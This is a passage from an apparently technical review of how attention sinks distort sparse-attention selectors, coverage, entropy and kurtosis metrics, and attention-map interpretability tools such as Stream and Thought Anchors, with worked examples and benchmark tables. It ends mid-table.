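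InfLLM-V2, a block selector used in several released models with 8 billion parameters, always keeps the block that contains the sink. For each query it selects 96 blocks of 64 tokens. Of these, 34 are compulsory: the first block, a local window of 32 blocks and the query's own block. The other 62 are the highest-scoring of the remaining blocks. Because every query keeps the first block whatever its score, a link to that block gives no information about what the query matched.

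In *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) keep the first block only if it ranks high enough. Their selector keeps 16 blocks of 128 tokens for each query. It always includes the query's own block and fills the remaining places using a small scoring network, which ranks each block by the score of its best token. In early experiments, they also always included the first block and a local window, because an untrained selector might otherwise miss basic context.

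Even without the rule, the trained selector chose the first block with high probability in all layers and heads. One early block was selected so often that the software had to divide the work on it among many processing units. This is expected, because the selector is trained to match the main model's attention, which has a sink, so it learns to select the sink too.

Lai and colleagues conclude that the rule is unnecessary. Their models scored within a point of each other with and without it on nearly every benchmark. The exception was a retrieval test at 32,000 tokens, where the scores differed by 4.3 points, so the conclusion is less secure for long contexts.

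Their maps also show why overlap between masks can mislead. Different groups of heads selected different distant blocks, but they all selected the first block and the nearby ones. Two groups with nothing else in common would still share at least two of their 16 blocks. A researcher who compares masks by overlap would count those shared blocks as evidence that the groups attend to similar content.

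### Why a selector can lose the needle when it has room

*Lost in a Few Heads* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) traced failures to find a fact in released sparse models to a cause other than the sink. The sink was a plausible cause because it takes places from other keys. The paper's main test asks for the value paired with one identifier in a long list of similar pairs.

They replaced the selector's estimates with the true attention on each block, but kept the compulsory blocks and the number of places the same. They also gave selected heads full attention. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

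| Selection | InfLLM-V2-8B, 32,000 tokens | MiniCPM4.1-8B, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Released selector | 63.1 | 54.1 |
| True attention, for question and answer tokens | 95.3 | 97.5 |
| Full attention in three heads | 96.0 | 97.5 |
| Full attention in all other heads | 65.2 | 61.8 |
| Full attention in every head | 97.8 | 97.1 |

The first block had the same reserved place in the first two rows, so the sink cannot explain the difference between them. There was room for the needle, but the selector ranked it too low. Most of the loss came from three heads, each sharing its keys and values among a group of queries.

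InfLLM-V2 scores a block from the average of 32 neighbouring keys, which dilutes a single strong one. Zhang and Chen express this with two blocks of $L$ tokens. One contains a needle token whose score is $\Delta$ above its neighbours, and in the other every token scores $\delta$ above the same baseline. With averaging over $w$ keys, the selector wrongly prefers the second block whenever

$$\delta + \log L < \Delta < w\,\delta$$

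The left-hand inequality ensures that the needle's block has more attention than the rival block, and the right-hand one ensures that its average score is lower. In the invented row, a needle token scores about 8.0 above the background. If a block of 64 tokens contained only one needle token, a rival block whose tokens all scored between 0.25 and 3.9 above the background would displace that block under averaging, despite having less attention.

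Averaging dilutes the sink's score in the same way. In the invented row, that score is about 12.1 above the background, but averaging over 32 keys reduces the gap to 0.38. An averaging selector could therefore miss the sink too, which is a practical reason to reserve its place. A selector that scores each block by its best token, as in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, doesn't have this problem.

Selectors that score every token separately showed no such loss. DeepSeek-V3.2, which selects 2,048 tokens for each query, answered every question correctly at context lengths of 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. Zhang and Chen tested only two models of this kind, on one task where both were close to perfect. The three failing heads also belong to one family of models. Under another selector, MoBA, the loss was spread over hundreds of heads.

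The failing heads show that a link missing from a mask can mislead a reader as much as one that is kept. These heads attend to the needle when its block is available, but their masks often include the first block and omit the needle's. Someone reading those masks would wrongly conclude that the needle is irrelevant to these heads.

### For efficient inference, keeping the sink is correct

None of this justifies dropping the sink from a model in use, since the sink is often the most valuable single key for reproducing the output of full attention. Keeping it takes up one of every 96 selected blocks in InfLLM-V2 and one of every 16 in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*.

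The results support this use. Nawrot and colleagues found that larger models with sparse attention outperformed smaller ones with full attention using the same amount of compute. Lai and colleagues converted a 109-billion-parameter model to their method and continued training it on long texts. At 128,000 tokens, with each query attending to at most 2,048 of them, the model scored 72.1 on one set of long-context tests and 45.9 on another. With full attention, the scores were 72.0 and 46.5.

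The places for distant content contribute to this performance along with the sink, even though the link to the first block is the more consistent feature of the maps. Lai and colleagues also trained a model with the same total number of places that always attended to the first block and a window of recent tokens. It predicted text from AI agent tasks less well than the model that chose its blocks.

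The error arises only when someone interprets a link kept by the mask as a source of content. Xiao and colleagues' control experiment, which replaced the first tokens with newlines, suggests that a mask for Llama-2-13B has to keep the first tokens even though the words in them contribute little to the model's predictions.

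## What does a sink do to coverage and sparsity figures?

The sink's weight counts towards coverage like any other weight, so a mask can reach high coverage by keeping the sink and little else. Coverage alone does not distinguish such a mask from one that keeps the tokens the head draws information from.

### One row under four targets

The table shows what a coverage-threshold mask keeps from the invented row of 8,192 keys at four targets.

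| Target | Keys kept | Contents of the mask | Sparsity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | Sink | 99.99 |
| 0.95 | 5 | Sink and needle | 99.94 |
| 0.97 | 2,052 | Sink, needle and 2,047 background keys | 75 |
| 0.99 | 6,146 | Sink, needle and 6,141 background keys | 25 |

The first mask covers 90% of the attention with one key in 8,192. That key is the sink, so the mask contains nothing the head retrieves from the text, despite its high coverage and sparsity. Raising the target to 95% adds the whole needle, and raising it further to 97% adds 2,047 keys that have almost no weight. Two researchers could therefore report that the same head attends to five tokens or to a quarter of the text, depending on which of these two targets they chose.

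The target of 0.95 isolates the needle here only because the sink has a weight of 0.90. If the sink's weight were 0.96 and the other keys shared the remainder in the same proportions, the 0.95 mask would contain only the sink. With a sink weight of 0.80, it would contain 3,076 keys. The ratio of the needle's weight to the background's is the same in all three cases.

### Coverage without the sink

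Sink-excluded coverage removes the sink tokens from both the kept and the total attention. If $S$ is the set of sink tokens, it is

$$C_i^{-S} = \frac{\sum_{j \notin S} M_{ij} A_{ij}}{\sum_{j \notin S} A_{ij}}$$

In the invented row, the denominator is 0.10. Sink-excluded coverage is 0 for the sink-only mask and 0.06/0.10, or 60%, for the mask with the sink and the needle. It is only 70% for the mask with 2,052 keys, because the extra 2,047 keys add 0.01 to the numerator.

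If a mask keeps the sink, and the sink has weight $a$, sink-excluded coverage follows directly from ordinary coverage:

$$C_i^{-S} = \frac{C_i - a}{1 - a}$$

The same coverage of 0.95 therefore means different things in different rows.

| Weight of the sink | Sink-excluded coverage at a coverage of 0.95 (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95 |
| 0.40 | 92 |
| 0.65 | 86 |
| 0.90 | 50 |
| 0.95 | 0 |

A sink can also make coverage look too low. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) tracks 1,000 vocabulary entries in each of several models and measures how much attention goes to them. These entries occupy 64% to 68% of the positions in a sample of a million tokens but receive only 18% to 42% of the attention. Almost all of the gap comes from the first position, which the paper counts separately. That position takes 40% of the attention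 in GPT-2 and Gemma-2, 49% in Qwen-3 and 65% in two Llama models, so no choice of vocabulary entries could have covered more than 35% in the Llama models. The paper therefore also gives a sink-excluded coverage figure, which is the tracked entries' share of the attention outside the first position.

Sink-excluded coverage is unreliable when the sink receives nearly all the attention. If a head puts 99% of its attention on the sink and spreads the rest evenly, the measure reflects only how much of that diffuse 1% the mask keeps. Averages across queries can then mislead. Suppose a mask keeps none of the non-sink attention for a query with a sink weight of 0.99, and 90% of it for a query with a sink weight of 0.20. The mean of the two percentages is 45%, but the mask keeps 89% of the two queries' combined non-sink attention. Reporting sink mass next to sink-excluded coverage makes such cases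 visible.

### Why coverage seemed to limit the error

Researchers adopted coverage as a target because it limits how far a mask can change a head's output. Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *SampleAttention*, used this argument to justify a faster way of processing long prompts. They define the cumulative residual attention (CRA) of a mask as the lowest coverage that any query has under it:

$$\mathrm{CRA}(M) = \min_i \sum_{j \le i} M_{ij} A_{ij}$$

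Their lemma assumes that no value vector has a norm above $R$. If sparse attention is to stay within an error of $\epsilon$, then

$$\mathrm{CRA}(M) \ge 1 - \frac{\epsilon}{R}$$

They measure a vector's norm by adding up the absolute values of its entries, but the reasoning also works for Euclidean length. Their formula doesn't renormalise the kept weights, so the error is the sum of the dropped contributions. The dropped keys have a total weight of $1 - C_i$, and none has a value vector with norm above $R$, so the norm of the error is at most $(1 - C_i)R$.

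This reasoning proves that high coverage is sufficient for a small error, but not that it is necessary, although the lemma is worded that way. In the invented row, where $R$ is 1, a mask that keeps only the sink has a coverage of 0.90 and an error of at most 0.10. A mask that drops only the sink has a coverage of 0.10 and, without renormalisation, an error of 0.09. The two masks share no keys and differ greatly in coverage, yet their errors can be almost equal.

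An error of 0.10 looks small beside an ordinary value vector of length 1. But everything outside the sink contributes at most 0.10 to this row's output, so the bound permits the loss of all the content. In general, the keys outside a sink of weight $a$ contribute at most $(1-a)R$. If the mask keeps the sink, the permitted error as a fraction of that maximum is

$$\frac{(1-C_i)R}{(1-a)R} = 1 - C_i^{-S}$$

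Sink-excluded coverage therefore expresses the same bound relative to the most that the content could contribute. At a coverage of 0.95 and a sink weight of 0.90, the bound allows an error half as large as that maximum.

Later work on coverage thresholds still relies on a limit for the values. *Training-free sparse attention based on cumulative energy filtering* (2026) assumes one in its analysis of top-p selection. *Coverage-Verified Sparse Attention* (2026) replaces the bound with an exact equation for renormalised outputs. If $\tilde{o}_i$ is the output from the kept keys alone and $\bar{o}_i$ is the output from the dropped keys alone, each with its weights rescaled to sum to 1, then

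$$\lVert o_i - \tilde{o}_i \rVert = (1 - C_i)\,\lVert \tilde{o}_i - \bar{o}_i \rVert$$

The paper uses the equation to justify checking each head's coverage and accepting the sparse output if coverage is high enough, because a small $1 - C_i$ keeps the error small whatever the dropped keys contain. For the sink-only mask, $1 - C_i$ is 0.10. If the background values cancel out, the distance between the two outputs is about 0.6, so the error is about 0.06. This error is small compared with the output of a head that has no sink, but it is as large as the needle's whole contribution.

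*Beyond Sparse Weights* (2026) derives a similar factorisation but stresses the other factor. Dropping the same amount of weight can cause no error if the dropped values cancel out, or a large error if they reinforce each other. *ClusterAttention* (2026) also finds two factors and notes that sparse attention methods commonly focus on the missed weight. The three papers agree on the algebra but differ on whether coverage is a good enough guide on its own. That depends on whether the goal is to reproduce an output or to find out what a head read.

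Zhu and colleagues take the minimum coverage over queries so that every query keeps enough of its attention. That would protect a query that attends to the text while most others attend to the sink. But to save time, SampleAttention samples some of the queries, sums the weights each key receives and selects keys from the totals. Suppose 99 of 100 sampled queries give the sink 96% of their attention and one gives it 20%. The sink's average weight is 0.952, so it meets a target of 0.95 by itself, and the remaining query is left with a coverage of 0.20. SampleAttention also keeps a window of recent tokens, but this helps that query only if the text it attends to is nearby.

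### Sink-only collapse and noise accumulation

*CRISP* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the two failures of coverage thresholds in FlexPrefill, a common baseline for processing long prompts. FlexPrefill sorts heads into two types by how concentrated their attention is. For concentrated heads, it uses the last block of queries to estimate the attention on each column of the map (one key across all queries) and each diagonal (one distance from the query). It adds columns and diagonals from highest weight to lowest until each set reaches a coverage target $\gamma$, usually 0.95. It also keeps the first and last blocks.

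If the sink's weight is at least $\gamma$, the selection stops before it reaches any content. Nguyen and colleagues call this sink-only collapse and point out that the mask still satisfies the error bound. If the sink and the content together weigh less than $\gamma$, the selection continues into the background and collects keys with almost no weight, which they call noise accumulation. In the invented row, the mask for a target of 0.90 shows sink-only collapse, and the mask for 0.97 shows noise accumulation.

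They estimate the number of background keys from the attention still missing, divided by the weight $\varepsilon$ of one background key:

$$N_{\text{noise}} = \frac{\gamma - a_{\text{sink}} - a_{\text{content}}}{\varepsilon} \approx (\gamma - a_{\text{sink}} - a_{\text{content}})\,n$$

The approximation on the right sets $\varepsilon$ to $1/n$ in a text of $n$ tokens. For the invented row at a target of 0.97, it gives 82 keys, but the true count is 2,047. The approximation fails because $\varepsilon \approx 1/n$ holds only if the background has nearly all the attention, which is impossible in a row with a strong sink. If the background has a total weight of $b$, each background key has about $b/n$, and the count is larger by a factor of $1/b$. The count still grows in proportion to $n$ if the total weights of the sink, the content and the background stay the same.

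The number of keys needed to reach a coverage target can grow even faster if the scores stay the same instead. Suppose the invented text grows from 8,192 to 100,000 tokens and every new key has the background score. The sink's weight falls to 0.62, the needle's falls to 0.04, and the background's rises to 0.34. Reaching a target of 0.95, which took five keys before, now takes about 85,000.

Nguyen and colleagues also checked where attention concentrates in two models, using 128-token blocks. In 91.3% of the heads measured in Llama-3.1-8B and 98.3% in Qwen2.5-7B, the block with the most attention contained either the first tokens or the most recent ones. These percentages include heads that attend mainly to the previous few words, so they are not the share of heads with a sink.

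### A threshold based on the background

CRISP replaces the coverage target for concentrated heads with a noise floor. It sets aside the first and last blocks, which it always keeps, and computes the average weight $\mu$ of the remaining blocks. It then selects every block $j$ whose weight $p_j$ is above a multiple $\alpha$ of that average:

$$\mu = \frac{\max(1 - a_{\text{first}} - a_{\text{last}},\, 0)}{N_b - 2}, \qquad p_j > \alpha\mu$$

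Here $N_b$ is the number of blocks, and the recommended value of $\alpha$ is 1. CRISP averages attention over the last block of queries and applies the rule separately to columns and diagonals, but a single row is enough to illustrate it.

The invented row has 64 blocks of 128 tokens. If all four needle tokens lie in one block in the middle of the text, the weights are as follows.

| Block | Weight | Multiple of $\mu$ |
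|---|---|---|
| First, with the sink | 0.9006 | Set aside |
| Last | 0.0006 | Set aside |
| Needle | 0.0606 | 38 |
| Each other block | 0.0006 | 0.4 |

The 62 blocks between the first and last have a total weight of 0.0988, so their average, $\mu$, is 0.0016. Only the needle's block exceeds $\mu$, so the rule keeps three blocks in all. The result would be the same with a sink of 0.80 or 0.96, because the needle, the background and the average would change in proportion. A coverage target on the same blocks would keep one block at 0.90, two at 0.95 and 17 at 0.97.

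A block can pass the noise floor without containing content. If a head read nothing from the text, $\mu$ would fall to the background level, and small random differences would put some blocks above it. If those differences were spread evenly around the average, about half the blocks would pass.

CRISP also keeps at least eight blocks in each direction, a minimum it adopts from FlexPrefill. In the invented row, it would therefore keep background blocks as well as the needle's block. Even when the sink alone meets the target, FlexPrefill keeps the next strongest blocks up to the minimum, which in this row would include the needle's block.

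### Results against FlexPrefill and full attention

Nguyen and colleagues compared the methods on three benchmarks. InfiniteBench uses texts of up to 131,000 tokens, RULER uses 4,000 to 131,000, and LongBench uses 4,000 to 16,000. The table gives average scores, and its heading gives the FlexPrefill target.

| Tests | Model | Full attention | FlexPrefill, 0.95 | FlexPrefill, 0.97 | CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
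| InfiniteBench | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 47.4 | 47.3 | 48.7 |
| InfiniteBench | Qwen2.5-7B | 24.0 | 25.5 | 26.7 | 28.7 |
| RULER | Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 89.2 | 89.1 | 88.8 |
| RULER | Qwen2.5-7B | 75.8 | 75.5 | 75.8 | 76.2 |
| LongBench | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.8 | 46.9 | 47.1 | 47.8 |
| LongBench | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.8 | 45.6 | 46.5 | 47.2 |

CRISP does better than FlexPrefill in every comparison except RULER on Llama. Nguyen and colleagues attribute that exception to tasks that combine information from many places, where the noise floor can discard blocks of moderate weight. At 512,000 tokens, CRISP computes attention 5.2 times as fast as full attention, while FlexPrefill at 0.95 is 4.4 times as fast. The gap grows at long lengths, which fits their account of noise accumulation.

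The largest differences are in tasks that require finding a single item.

| Task | Model | Full attention | FlexPrefill, 0.95 | FlexPrefill, 0.97 | CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key-value retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B | 62.6 | 43.8 | 48.4 | 61.6 |
| Passkey | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.3 | 22.4 | 37.0 | 50.3 |
| English passage retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5 | 82.0 | 83.0 | 94.5 |
| English passage retrieval | Qwen2.5-7B | 100.0 | 75.0 | 85.5 | 88.5 |

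Nguyen and colleagues present these gains as proof of sink-only collapse and say that a higher target does not improve retrieval. Their results contradict the second claim, since the score rises from 0.95 to 0.97 in every row of the table. This improvement is compatible with collapse, because a higher target should help if the sink alone had met the lower one in some heads. It also suggests that tuning can repair part of the damage.

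The passkey result is weaker evidence for the noise floor than its size suggests. With full attention, Qwen2.5-7B answered almost no passkey questions correctly, so CRISP did not restore an ability that FlexPrefill had removed. The gain also seems to come from CRISP's new rule for sorting heads rather than from the noise floor. CRISP changes both how heads are sorted and how blocks are selected, and it treats a head as concentrated if at least 20% of its attention goes to the first and last 128 tokens. The sorting rule alone raised Qwen's InfiniteBench average from 25.5 to 29.7, while the noise floor alone raised it only to 25.7. The passkey task accounts for most of CRISP's gain in that average. On Llama, the noise floor alone produced the whole improvement, from 47.4 to 48.7, so the Llama results are better evidence for the noise floor.

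These inference benchmarks show that a model answers more questions when it can attend to the blocks that CRISP selects, but they are weak evidence of whether a given head read a given block. A link to a block that CRISP always keeps is uninformative, as is a link to the first block in InfLLM-V2.

### Sparsity, key counts and entropy

Many papers measure how sparse attention is by counting the keys needed to reach a given share of the total attention. Zhu and colleagues define a head's sparsity degree as the largest share of links that a mask can drop while CRA stays at a target. At a target of 0.95 and a length of 90,000 tokens, the sparsity degree ranged from 27.4% in one first-layer head to 99.8% in the sparsest head. At that target, a head that gives a single sink more than 95% of every query's attention has a sparsity degree of nearly 100%, even if it spreads the rest over the whole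 text.

*Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) counts the keys needed to cover 75% of the attention from the last token of 4,000-token texts in Llama-3-8B. It finds that a small number is enough, especially in deeper layers, but it does not separate out the sink. If the sink takes 65%, as the first position does on average in the two Llama models above, the other keys need to supply only 10 percentage points, or 29% of the non-sink attention. In the invented row, one key is enough to reach 75%.

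Attention entropy has the same problem. It measures how widely a row spreads its attention:

$$H_i = -\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} \log A_{ij}$$

Entropy is 0 if one key has all the attention and $\log n$ if $n$ keys share it equally. Its exponential, $e^{H}$, is a common estimate of the number of keys that matter. If one sink has weight $a$, the entropy splits into two parts:

$$H_i = \underbrace{-a\log a - (1-a)\log(1-a)}_{\text{sink against the rest}} + (1-a)\,H_i^{-S}$$

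The last factor, $H_i^{-S}$, is the entropy of the other weights after rescaling them to sum to 1. A strong sink multiplies it by a small number, so differences in how the head treats the rest of the text almost disappear.

The table compares the invented row with a row that has the same sink but spreads the remaining attention evenly over all other keys.

| Row | Entropy | $e^{H}$ | $e^{H}$ without the sink |
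|---|---|---|---|
| Sink, needle and background | 0.84 | 2.3 | 165 |
| Sink and even background | 1.23 | 3.4 | 8,191 |

Both rows seem to depend on two or three keys when the sink is included, but the second row is completely unselective when the sink is left out. Low entropy therefore cannot show that a head picks out particular content. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* defines entropy alongside sink mass and reports the layer with the highest sink mass.

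*Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* reports low entropy in every layer of the model it examines, with a large drop after the first layer. Sinks alone could produce this drop, because the lowest layers of Llama-2-7B and GPT-2 give the sink little attention. Early heads may also be less selective for other reasons, and the published entropies do not distinguish between the two explanations.

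The paper also reports how many keys a model needs to reach 95% of its usual performance. The number is 0.001% of the context for finding one needle and 8.87% for counting words. It correlates with average entropy across task types (coefficient 0.85), so entropy contains some information about the task despite the sink. In one test, a single key per query was enough to find a needle among a million tokens. A head whose strongest key is the sink would then keep only the sink, so the needle's content probably reached the answer through heads that ranked the needle first.

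A token count is easier to interpret when it excludes the sink. Joshi, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Context Sparsity*, always kept 64 sink tokens and varied the number of other tokens that a model could attend to. On difficult tests at 32,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-27B came close to its full performance with four retrieved tokens, while the smallest model in the family reached only 87% with 128. The masks applied only while the model generated its answer. The model had already processed the prompt with full attention, so facts could have moved to other positions by then.

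### Which tokens the mask misses

*Less Is More* (2025) describes high coverage, which it calls attention recall, as necessary for accuracy. *SAS* (2026) makes that doubtful as a general rule. It compares a selector trained for the model's final performance with one trained to imitate full attention. The selector trained for final performance covers less of the attention in almost all layers, but its selections across layers together include more of the tokens in a reference set derived from full attention. Its coverage is still lower when each key is weighted by its value norm. In the invented row, such weighting reduces the coverage of the sink-only mask from 90% to 47%, which partly corrects the figure.

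*Attention-Mass Condensation for Sparse Decoding* (2026) reports that a selector can have high coverage, keeping more than 90% of the attention, and still miss the positions that matter for a particular decision. Its measurements of retained attention looked good even in some cases where retrieval failed badly.

Kobayashi, Yamaguchi and Tokui (2026), in *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention*, compare coverage with accuracy. Their method groups similar keys into clusters of about 2,048 tokens, and each query selects clusters totalling up to a sixteenth of the text. They replaced the method's estimated cluster ranking with one based on true attention and tested Qwen3.5-4B on two retrieval tasks, MK-2 and MK-3, at 512,000 tokens.

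| Task | Ranking | Coverage (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MK-2 | Estimated | 77.4 | 96.0 |
| MK-2 | True attention | 80.8 | 98.0 |
| MK-3 | Estimated | 76.9 | 93.3 |
| MK-3 | True attention | 80.5 | 94.0 |

Coverage rose by a similar amount on both tasks, but accuracy returned to the level of full attention only on MK-2 (98.0%). On MK-3, it remained below the 96.0% that full attention scored. Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that the harm from missing attention depends on which tokens the mask misses, since a token with the answer matters more than one that repeats information available elsewhere. This is plausible, but the results support it only weakly, because each accuracy figure comes from 50 questions and the gain on MK-2 is one question.

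In their other comparisons, too, higher coverage did not preserve more accuracy. A larger model in the same family had slightly lower coverage than Qwen3.5-4B but lost less accuracy. When they trained the selector to match the true distribution of attention over clusters, the attention it retained on separate documents rose from 67.4% to 69.5%, but accuracy on MK-3 fell from 92.7% to 91.0%.

Leaving out the start of the text can also reduce accuracy. With half the usual number of selected tokens, always keeping the first 1,024 positions raised accuracy from 76.7% to 86.0% on MK-2 and from 82.7% to 90.0% on MK-3. Kobayashi and colleagues added this block to retain sinks, but it also contains the opening words of the prompt, and they did not test the effect of keeping the sinks separately from the effect of keeping those words.

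## How do sinks affect the maps of a long-context interpretability tool?

An interpretability tool whose selector comes from an inference method will tend to keep the start of the text too. Rosser and colleagues' tool, Stream, is built this way.

### How Stream builds a mask

Stream is a modified version of Hierarchically Pruned Attention (HiP). *A Training-Free Sub-Quadratic Cost Transformer Model Serving Framework with Hierarchically Pruned Attention* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) presents HiP, which estimates the highest-scoring keys for a query without computing every score. Neighbouring keys tend to have similar scores, so HiP can use one key to represent a whole stretch of text. On LongBench, with Llama-3.1-8B and about 1,000 keys per query, HiP kept 98% of the average score of full attention. A mask of initial sink tokens and a sliding window of about that size kept 61%, so these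 tasks need much more than the sink.

For each head and each block of queries, Stream proceeds as follows:

1. It divides the keys into $k$ branches of equal length.
2. It halves every branch, which gives $2k$ branches.
3. It scores each branch by its first valid block, the first one that the queries are allowed to attend to. The score is the highest dot product between any query in the query block and any key in that block.
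4. It keeps the $k$ branches with the highest scores and returns to step 2, until each branch is a single block.

Rosser and colleagues use one value of $k$ for the whole model. They search for the smallest value at which the masked model still generates two consecutive tokens of its original output. In tests of this criterion, a model that reproduced two tokens usually reproduced the rest of its output. The first three layers keep full attention, because Lee and colleagues found that pruning the early layers severely harms performance.

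All heads share one $k$, so the head that needs the most blocks determines how many the others keep. Many of the kept links may therefore be unnecessary.

### Why the first block survives the search

This search always keeps a strong sink at the first token in the final mask. Rosser and colleagues do not report this as a finding, but it follows from the algorithm. After every halving, the branch at the start of the text begins with the first block, which contains the first token. With ordinary causal attention, every query can attend to that token, so the first block always represents its branch. If that block is one of the $k$ best for a group of queries, fewer than $k$ blocks in the whole text score higher, so fewer than $k$ rival branches can beat it in any round, and it reaches the final mask.

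Other blocks have no such guarantee. Suppose that in the invented row of 8,192 tokens, the four needle tokens lie in the 102nd of 256 blocks, all queries in the last block behave alike, and $k$ is 4.

| Round | Blocks in the needle's branch | Block that Stream scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97–128 | 97 |
| 2 | 97–112 | 97 |
| 3 | 97–104 | 97 |
| 4 | 101–104 | 101 |
| 5 | 101–102 | 101 |
| 6 | 102 | 102 |

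The needle's block has the second-highest score in the text, but Stream does not compute that score until the last round. Until then, a background block represents the needle's branch, and all background blocks tie. The first block takes one of the four places in each round, which leaves three places for seven tied branches. The needle's chance of surviving the first five rounds is therefore $(3/7)^5$, or 1.4%. Keeping the first block and picking three others at random would find the needle 1.2% of the time. The search is more likely to find the needle in real texts if the keys around it also score above the background, but a link missing from a Stream map is still weak evidence that a head did not attend to a block.

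Lee and colleagues represent each branch by its central token and prove, for a simplified case with two branches, that the branch whose central token scores higher is more likely to contain the best key. Stream represents each branch by its first block, which weakens this argument. If the best key lies in the earlier of two neighbouring branches, it is on average almost as close to the start of the later branch as to the start of its own, so comparing the two starts is little better than chance. However, Stream's rule ensures that the search never overlooks a strong first-token sink, whereas HiP scores the first token only once its branch has become very short.

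*Extending Language Model Context Up to 3 Million Tokens* (2025) describes HiP's successor, which estimates which token scores highest in each chunk of text. A tracing tool based on this selector should miss fewer needles. It would still keep a strong sink, because the sink would be the highest-scoring token in its chunk.

### Reasoning traces and the peak at the start

Rosser and colleagues first applied Stream to the reasoning traces of DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on mathematics problems. They were looking for thought anchors, which are steps that have an outsized influence on the rest of the reasoning (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, *Thought Anchors*, 2025). They divided each trace into blocks of 32 tokens and had GPT-4o label every block with one of eight functions, such as problem setup, plan generation, active computation or self-checking.

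The masks dropped 97% to 99% of the links in traces of 3,000, 6,000 and 10,000 tokens. If the lower rate belongs to the shortest trace, each row kept about three blocks at both ends of the range, because 3,000 tokens make 94 blocks and 10,000 make 313. That estimate counts every cell of the square table, and counting only the cells that causal attention permits would roughly halve it. Either way, a sink in the first block takes up a large share of each row's kept blocks, and the query's own block may take up another.

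Rosser and colleagues then measured how much attention each block receives from later blocks, which they call its vertical attention score. Problem setup and final answer blocks consistently scored highest. Rosser and colleagues attribute these peaks to attention sinks at the beginning and to strong attention between neighbouring positions near the end. The last blocks are followed only by nearby blocks, so no distant queries lower their average. Longer traces also had peaks at plan generation, self-checking and uncertainty management, where the model expresses doubt or changes course. In shorter traces, active computation dominated instead.

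Sinks could plausibly explain this, but the study does not test it. The problem setup may also matter for its content. When Bogdan and colleagues replaced problem-setup sentences in a larger model's reasoning, the effect on the final answer was moderate to high. A peak in the map would look the same whether it came from a sink or from the importance of the content.

### How a sink makes a head look selective

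Rosser and colleagues chose which heads to inspect by a method from Bogdan and colleagues, who define receiver heads as heads that narrow their attention to a few particular sentences. They measure this narrowing by kurtosis. If $x_j$ is the average attention that sentence $j$ receives from later sentences, the kurtosis of a head over $n$ sentences is

$$\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (x_j-\bar{x})^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (x_j-\bar{x})^2\right)^2}$$

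Kurtosis raises deviations from the mean to the fourth power, so outliers affect it strongly, and a column of sink attention is an extreme outlier. The table shows the kurtosis of three invented heads in a trace of 144 sentences, the average length in *Thought Anchors*. All the other sentences receive the same small amount of attention.

| Sentences that stand out | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| One with a sink | 142 |
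| Four, equally | 34 |
| One with a sink, and four that stand out a tenth as much | 131 |

With a single outlier, the score is $n^2/(n-1)-3$, no matter how far the outlier is above the other values. A head that attends only to a sink therefore scores more than four times as high as a head that picks out four sentences. In the last row, the four sentences slightly reduce the score.

Ranking heads by kurtosis can therefore select sink heads whenever the scores cover the part of the text that contains the sink. This can happen in Stream, whose scores include the opening blocks. The highest possible kurtosis also rises with the number of blocks, from 92 at 3,000 tokens to 311 at 10,000, so values from different lengths are not directly comparable. Rosser and colleagues report that the method identified different heads at different lengths and that receiver heads were harder to find in longer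 texts.

### How *Thought Anchors* treats the opening sentences

Bogdan and colleagues studied 20 reasoning traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten problems. For every head, they averaged the attention between each pair of sentences. They then computed a vertical score for each sentence, using only pairs at least four sentences apart.

They describe no correction for sinks, but their procedure probably avoids the strongest sink. They number sentences from the start of the model's reasoning, after the prompt, so their scores exclude a sink at the prompt's first token. The four-sentence gap removes much of the attention between neighbours, and they leave out the part of each trace after the model settles on an answer. They find that plan generation, uncertainty management and self-checking receive the most attention from receiver heads. The two peaks that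 dominate Stream's scores lie in regions these choices exclude or play down.

A delimiter within the reasoning could still act as a sink. The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis largely agree on which sentences stand out, with a mean correlation of 0.60 between their scores. Bogdan and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that the heads identify important sentences. But a shared sink would also make heads agree, and the scores of randomly selected heads also correlate, at 0.45.

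Position also affects the scores. Later sentences compete with more earlier ones for attention, which lowers their scores, but they are also closer to the sentences that follow, which raises them. Bogdan and colleagues see no reason why the two effects should cancel. In exploratory checks, they found no evidence that position invalidates the findings, and they made no adjustment beyond the four-sentence gap.

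### Causal tests of receiver heads and anchors

Bogdan and colleagues also removed the heads with the highest kurtosis from the model and measured its accuracy on 32 problems. They compared this with its accuracy after removing control heads from the same layers.

| Heads removed, out of 1,920 | Accuracy without receiver heads (%) | Accuracy without control heads (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.1 | 64.1 |
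| 256 | 48.8 | 52.7 |
| 512 | 27.7 | 37.3 |

The difference at 512 heads is statistically significant. It counts against the idea that receiver heads are mostly sink heads, because removing sink heads should do less damage than removing ordinary ones. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads* (2026) cites a finding that removing heads with strong BOS sinks has a negligible effect on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The comparison is indirect, since long reasoning may depend on different heads. The removal test also covers over a quarter of the model's heads, so it does not show whether the 16 heads used to score sentences matter.

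Bogdan and colleagues also test individual sentences in two other ways. In resampling, they have the model write 100 continuations that keep a given sentence and 100 that replace it. They exclude replacements with a similar meaning and compare the distributions of final answers. In attention suppression, they block all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and measure how the model's predictions change in each later sentence.

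Resampling is the better safeguard against sinks because it changes the text without altering the attention mechanism. Suppression removes the sentence from the softmax denominator, so suppressing a sentence that contains a sink could have a large effect even if no head uses its content. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that suppression makes the model process inputs unlike those it was trained on.

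| Measures compared | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
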